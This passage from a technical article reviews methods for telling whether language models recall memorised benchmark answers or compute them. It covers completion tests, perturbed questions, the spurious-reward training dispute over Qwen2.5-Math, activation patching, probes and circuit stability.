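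The traces also can't explain why Haiku drew on the user's suggestion, because the method uses the original model's attention patterns without tracing what caused them. Some of the checks on internal features are less independent than they look, because the researchers held the earlier layers at preset values, which guarantees that certain effects in those layers agree with the trace. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence. They also knew what they were looking for in these three problems, which someone auditing ordinary written reasoning rarely would.

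*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) proposes a check that can be run on many questions. One example is "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?", where the expected intermediate result is Justin Bieber and the answer is Pattie Mallette. The check tests whether Justin Bieber appears in the written reasoning, and whether probes or a similar tool detect him in the model's internal state, both at the question and at the first written step. Agreement between the two makes the written step more credible, but Justin Bieber could appear in both the reasoning and the internal state even if the model retrieved the answer directly, and only an intervention can rule that out.

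He and Wu intervened in this way on a written step in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model. The model first answered a question about ownership by writing a name. It then received a table of names and locker codes and had to give the code for the person it had named. They replaced the internal state at the written name with the state from a prompt that had a different owner. The model then gave the new owner's code from the current table in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12 without the swap. It gave the code from the other prompt's table in only 11, so in most cases it was looking up the new name rather than repeating a code carried over in the swapped state.

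Replacing the name's contribution to attention with averages in every layer reduced the number of correct codes only from 100 to 69 out of 128. The model could evidently still identify the owner in many cases, probably from the original facts still in the conversation. An experimenter who had only ablated the written name would have underestimated how much the model relied on it.

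## Finding memorised benchmark answers

A public benchmark is hard to keep out of training data. Its questions appear on websites and in code repositories, often next to worked solutions, and a model trained on web text may learn both. Researchers call this contamination. They can look for it by changing what they ask and comparing the answers, without examining the model's internals.

### Completing a question from its first part

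A model that has memorised a question should be able to finish it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on several models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. They gave each model the first part of benchmark questions and counted how often it produced the rest word for word.

One problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, was cut off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question. The table shows the share of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text.

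| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (a US competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench are newer than both models. Qwen completed many of the older questions and none of the new ones, which is hard to explain without contamination.

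The result depends on how much of the question the model is given. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions when given the first 80% of each, and Llama completed three, because there are few natural ways to finish a nearly complete question. A completion rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate on new questions.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model answered correctly when given an incomplete question. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. This is weaker evidence of memorised answers than it seems, because a model that restores the missing text can then solve the question normally. In the example, 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power whenever *n* divides 24, and 24 has eight divisors, seven of them above 1. Qwen wrote out a count of this kind before it answered.

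The test also misses questions that the model learned in another wording or language. A model might also know the answer to a question without being able to recite the question.

### Changed numbers and new problems

Another test changes the question and checks whether the answer changes correctly. Two benchmarks from 2024 do this for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. GSM-Symbolic turns problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers, while GSM1k consists of new problems in the style of the originals.

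The kind of mistake a model makes is more informative than its score. In the GSM8K problem about sheep, the right answer was 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. If Seattle has 23 sheep instead of 20, the other two numbers also change, because they are multiples of Seattle's, and the total becomes 23 + 92 + 184 = 299. A model that still answers 260 has probably recalled the old answer. A model that answers 289 may have made an addition error, since the new numbers are harder to add. A lower score on changed questions can therefore come from weak arithmetic as well as from memorisation.

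A correct answer to the changed question shows that the model can solve this kind of problem, but the model may still recall the answer to the original.

Newly written problems avoid the original text altogether, but they have to be equally difficult, and there have to be enough of them. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

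For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on 500 questions but more than 8 on the 30 questions of an AIME set. A gap of 8 points between MATH-500 and AIME 2025 could therefore be chance, even if the questions were equally hard. New problems also stop being useful once they are online and the next model trains on them.

### Qwen2.5-Math and the random rewards

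The best-known dispute about contamination began with a training method. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a question and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

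If two of four solutions are right, those two have $A = 1$ and become more likely, while the other two have $A = -1$ and become less likely.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with worse and worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of mathematics questions and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
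|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A coin toss is as likely to give each solution a positive $A$ as a negative one, so the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. The gains were also specific to Qwen models, as Llama and OLMo models trained in the same way mostly stayed flat or got worse. On AIME 2025, rewards not based on the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

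Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to contamination. They argue that Qwen had already memorised many of the answers and that training made it more likely to retrieve them. To test this, they generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no model could have been trained on. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

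But besides being new, these problems are long calculations with decimals, unlike the word problems in MATH-500. One answer is 8586.00036544592, and exact matches were so rare that the researchers had to give partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with these calculations, so new word problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a better control.

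### Recall or existing habits

Shao and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens behaviours the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

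These figures allow a rough check. Before training, the two kinds of answer together give

$$0.65 \times 60.9\% + 0.35 \times 28.0\% = 49.4\%$$

which matches the starting score. If the model had written code every time and nothing else had changed, it would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent code can therefore account for only about half of the 21.4 points from random rewards, unless writing code helps most on the questions where the model had not been using it.

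Part of the gain may come from an artificially low starting score. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reports that an unusual prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with ordinary prompting. These results don't show whether the gain comes from habits or recall, since a better prompt could help the model with either.

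Researchers also disagree about how random rewards can strengthen anything. GRPO's clipping rule limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, often to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 never reaches it, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 and probabilities can't exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argue that the rule therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Wu and colleagues apply the same argument to memorised answers, which tend to have high probabilities.

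Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They report gains from random rewards in Llama models too, so they don't accept contamination as the full explanation. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong solutions that could earn a reward by chance.

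The best evidence against a pure contamination account is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues took one checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B from the end of general pretraining and another from shortly after the start of a second stage with more task-focused data. They trained both on identical solutions with identical random rewards. The word problems were synthetic, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers. When the later checkpoint had written the solutions, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account doesn't explain this difference, because the same wrong answers earned the same rewards for both checkpoints.

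In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, the checkpoint never rose above 23%. The training data contained no questions whose answers the model could have recalled, so the instruction seems to have prompted a way of working that random rewards sometimes strengthened.

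However, the best runs exaggerate the typical gain. In the first experiment, the later checkpoint once went from 13.5% to 80% using the earlier checkpoint's solutions, but its average gain across 16 such runs was only 4.5 points. Random rewards can produce a large improvement in OLMo-2, but not reliably.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The two main explanations are also compatible, because training could have strengthened recall on some questions and useful habits on others. The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorised MATH-500 questions, but it doesn't show that recalled answers produced the 21-point gain.

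### Looking for the recalled answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs that spurious rewards had activated memorised answers. They compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times.

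Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a text high probability. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the right answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. They take this to mean that the model was getting worse at modelling the question while forming a shortcut to a stored answer. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, which they used as an uncontaminated control, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

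This divergence may be a sign of memorisation, but a model that gets better at solving a set of questions also assigns higher probability to their answers. The control questions, from LiveMathBench, are also much harder. The trained model got only 21% of them right, so its perplexity on them could be high because they are difficult rather than because it hasn't memorised the answers.

Next, the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Copying MLP outputs restored more accuracy than copying attention outputs. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, so this test alone doesn't single out a few middle layers. Yan and colleagues chose layers 18 to 20 partly because another measure of how much each MLP's weights shape the output began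 to rise there and peaked at layers 21 and 22.

They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of an answer, and that layers 21 onwards adapt the model's internal state to carry it. To test this, they reset the MLP blocks in selected layers of the trained model to their original weights.

| Version of the model | MATH-500, leaked questions | MinervaMath, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
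| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Accuracy on stable questions hardly changed. Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. These layers therefore account for only part of the gain.

Layers 18 to 22 are also not sufficient for the shortcut. When Yan and colleagues reset all the other layers, the model got 46% of the leaked MinervaMath questions right, slightly less than the original model. They conclude that the shortcut is partly spread through the network.

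In a further experiment, they selected ten MLP neurons in a layer and scaled their activations up or down. In layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. One question asked for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, which equals 2. The model answered 3 when the neurons' activations were reduced to a fifth of their normal strength. When the activations were tripled, it wrote out running totals that reached 2.519, then concluded that they were approaching 2, even though every term in the sum is positive and the totals could only increase.

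That answer did not follow from the written working. But the researchers had chosen the neurons partly because their output favoured the right answer's tokens. Amplifying neurons that push towards "2" could produce a 2 whether they normally help the model recall it or calculate it.

### A selective audit

Suppressing neurons on every question would disturb answers that nobody suspects of being memorised, so Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 19 to recognise leaked questions. They halved the activations of the 50 neurons that the probe ranked highest, but only when the probe scored a question higher than 99% of control prompts. If a correct answer then disappeared, they counted it as dependent on the shortcut.

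| Questions | Probe fired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy questions | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH sample | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The audit removed 19 correct answers from the suspected MATH-500 group. The probe flagged another 60 that were not removed, and it did not flag the remaining 49. So even if every removed answer was memorised, the audit confirmed only about 15% of the suspected cases.

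Any disturbance could only lower the suspected group's score, because the group was selected to start at 100%. Suppressing 50 random neurons on the same 79 questions would show how many correct answers the model loses through general damage. The zeros on new benchmarks show that the probe rarely fires on them, but it may be responding to the style of MATH-500 questions rather than to memorisation. Running the probe on new questions in that style would test this.

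### What counts as a leaked question

All of these experiments count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong at first and right later. But genuine improvement or luck can also cause that change. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right each time, it will be wrong first and right second in a quarter of cases, even if training has no effect.

The labels appear to be unstable. The original model should have failed on all the leaked questions, but in the reset experiment it got 78% of those from MATH-500 right. A difference in sampling or prompting may explain this. The original model could evidently solve most of these questions under some conditions, so training may have made it more consistent instead of unlocking stored answers.

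Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but the completion test gives another reason for doubt. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the benchmark's 272 questions, it could complete only one. The model might have stored the answers without the questions' wording, but a rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that it did.

The model got the stable questions right from the start, so the leaked questions are also harder for it. A probe that separates the two groups may therefore be detecting difficulty rather than memorisation. Harder questions probably need more steps and leave less room for error, so a small change to the weights could harm the model's answers to them most, even if it has memorised none of them. On LiveMathBench, however, the stable questions were more sensitive. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups,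 but it also shows that sensitivity to changes in these layers is not by itself a sign of memorisation.

The location of the effect doesn't distinguish recall from calculation either. In Llama-3-8B, MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answers to ordinary sums. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, so layers 18 to 23 are also in its second half. One of Yan and colleagues' examples asks for $a + b$ if $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ has the solution $a < x < b$. The model correctly wrote that $a = -1$ and $b = 5$, and the MLP block in layer 23 then strongly favoured "4". The researchers interpret this as retrieval, but the block could have been adding −1 and 5.

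In a failed attempt at the same question, the model skipped a step and wrote $b = 4$, which led to the answer 3. Several late MLP blocks still favoured "4". This could be explained by a stored answer or by the 4 that the model had just written as the value of $b$.

Finally, the evidence comes from one family of models. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, a much larger relative drop than in the 7-billion-parameter model. But if the labels were reliable, the trained model should have got all 38 right. Qwen3-8B also completed benchmark questions from memory, but patching its middle layers did not produce the pattern that Yan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They describe their result as evidence about the Qwen2.5 family, and it doesn't establish a general signature of memorised answers.

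### One direction for reasoning and recall

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong et al., 2025) makes a broader claim. As Yan and colleagues summarise it, a single direction in the residual stream often controls whether a model reasons or recalls, and researchers can steer the model along it. If such a direction worked for any question, an auditor could measure the model's activations along it instead of finding a separate circuit for each benchmark.

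Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, sets out a similar method for Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One group of prompts invites recall, such as famous quotations and trivia, and another calls for reasoning, such as complex word problems. The model answers each prompt many times. Zhang labels the activations as memorising if a recall prompt produces nearly identical answers, and as generalising if a reasoning prompt produces varied ones. The steering direction at a chosen layer is the difference between the two averages:

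$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{generalising}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{memorising}})$$

A linear probe estimates how strongly the model is memorising, as a score $m$ between 0 and 1. The method then scales the vector $v$ to length 1, multiplies it by $\alpha m$, and adds the result to the residual stream. The constant $\alpha$ sets the maximum size of this push, and multiplying by $m$ makes the push large only when the probe detects memorisation.

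The labels make it hard to know what the direction represents, because a quotation and a word problem also differ in topic, format and answer length, and any of these could separate the averages. How much a model's answers vary doesn't reliably show whether it memorised them either, since a model that reliably adds 36 and 59 will answer 95 every time, whether it computes the sum or recalls it.

Yan and colleagues' labels avoid part of this problem because both groups come from the same benchmark, but they mix memorisation with difficulty. A better test would train a model on the answers to a random half of a set of matched questions. If a direction separated the two halves and also worked on other subjects, that would be much stronger evidence of a general switch. The switch might not fully separate recall from computation, though, because the networks in *Reason to Rote* used intermediate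 results even for answers they had memorised.

### Circuit stability as a sign of generalisation

A different approach asks whether the model uses the same method across related questions. Sun calls this circuit stability and measures it with the connection scores for Gemma-2-2B's addition problems. If $c_s$ lists the effect of ablating each connection on problems of kind $s$, the model is stable when

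$$\text{average of } \rho(c_s, c_{s'}) > \varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rankings of connections and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold. The average covers pairs of problem kinds, weighted by how common they are. If there are several ways of dividing the task into kinds, the condition has to hold for all of them.

A model that had fully learned addition should treat $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, Gemma's circuits for problems with a longer first number and those with a longer second number fell into different families. Swapping the lengths also changed its accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 points, and Gemma generally did better with the longer number first. Accuracy also dropped sharply between some neighbouring kinds of problem, such as two six-digit numbers and a six-digit plus a seven-digit number.

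Instability can therefore point to a method that doesn't generalise and help researchers choose new questions to try. But it isn't a test for memorised answers, because a model could retrieve thousands of stored facts through one stable mechanism. Stability can also appear before any skill does. OLMo-2-1B, for example, reused the same components for addition while it was still guessing. Sun's evidence for addition is a correlation in one model. A stronger test would be to change the circuit and see whether generalisation improves.

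### Checking one suspicious answer

Suppose we ask Qwen2.5-7B how many integers $n > 1$ make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and it answers 7. No single test can show whether it recalled or computed the answer, but several tests together can narrow the possibilities. It makes sense to start with those that are quick to run and need no access to the model's activations. The fifth test swaps an intermediate result, and here it could replace the exponent 24 with 36. Deleting flat directions from the weights would be a poor additional test, because in OLMo-2 7B that edit damaged arithmetic as well as recitation.

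| Test | Result | What it supports | False conclusion still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give only the first 60% of the question | The model restores the rest exactly | The question was in the training data | "It recalled the answer." It may have restored the question and then solved it. |
| | It writes a different question | There is no sign of word-for-word storage | "The question is new to it." It may have learned a paraphrase or only the answer. |
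| 2. Change 24 to 36, which makes the answer 8 | It answers 8 | It can solve this kind of question | "It computed the 7." It may still recall the original answer. |
| | It answers 7 again | It may be recalling the old answer | "This must be recall." Forgetting to count 36 as its own divisor also gives 7. |
| 3. Ask many new questions of equal difficulty | It does as well as on the old ones | It has a general skill | "No old answer is memorised." A few may be. |
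| | It does clearly worse | The old benchmark may be contaminated | "Memory explains the gap." The new questions may be harder. |
| 4. Check whether the written steps lead to 7 | They do | The answer is consistent with calculation | "It used these steps." It may have written them to fit a recalled answer. |
| | They don't | The answer came from somewhere else | "It came from memory." The model may have guessed or calculated internally. |
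| 5. Swap an intermediate result | The answer changes as predicted | The model uses that result | "Nothing is memorised." A stored answer may also contribute, or the copied state may contain a finished answer. |
| | The answer stays at 7 | Another route may produce it | "It is recall." The swap may have missed the right layer or directions. |
| 6. Suppress the suspected recall components, and equally large control sets | Only the suspected components matter | They help to produce the answer | "They store it." They may do the arithmetic. |
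| | The answer survives | The model can answer without them | "It computed the answer." Other components may also store it. |
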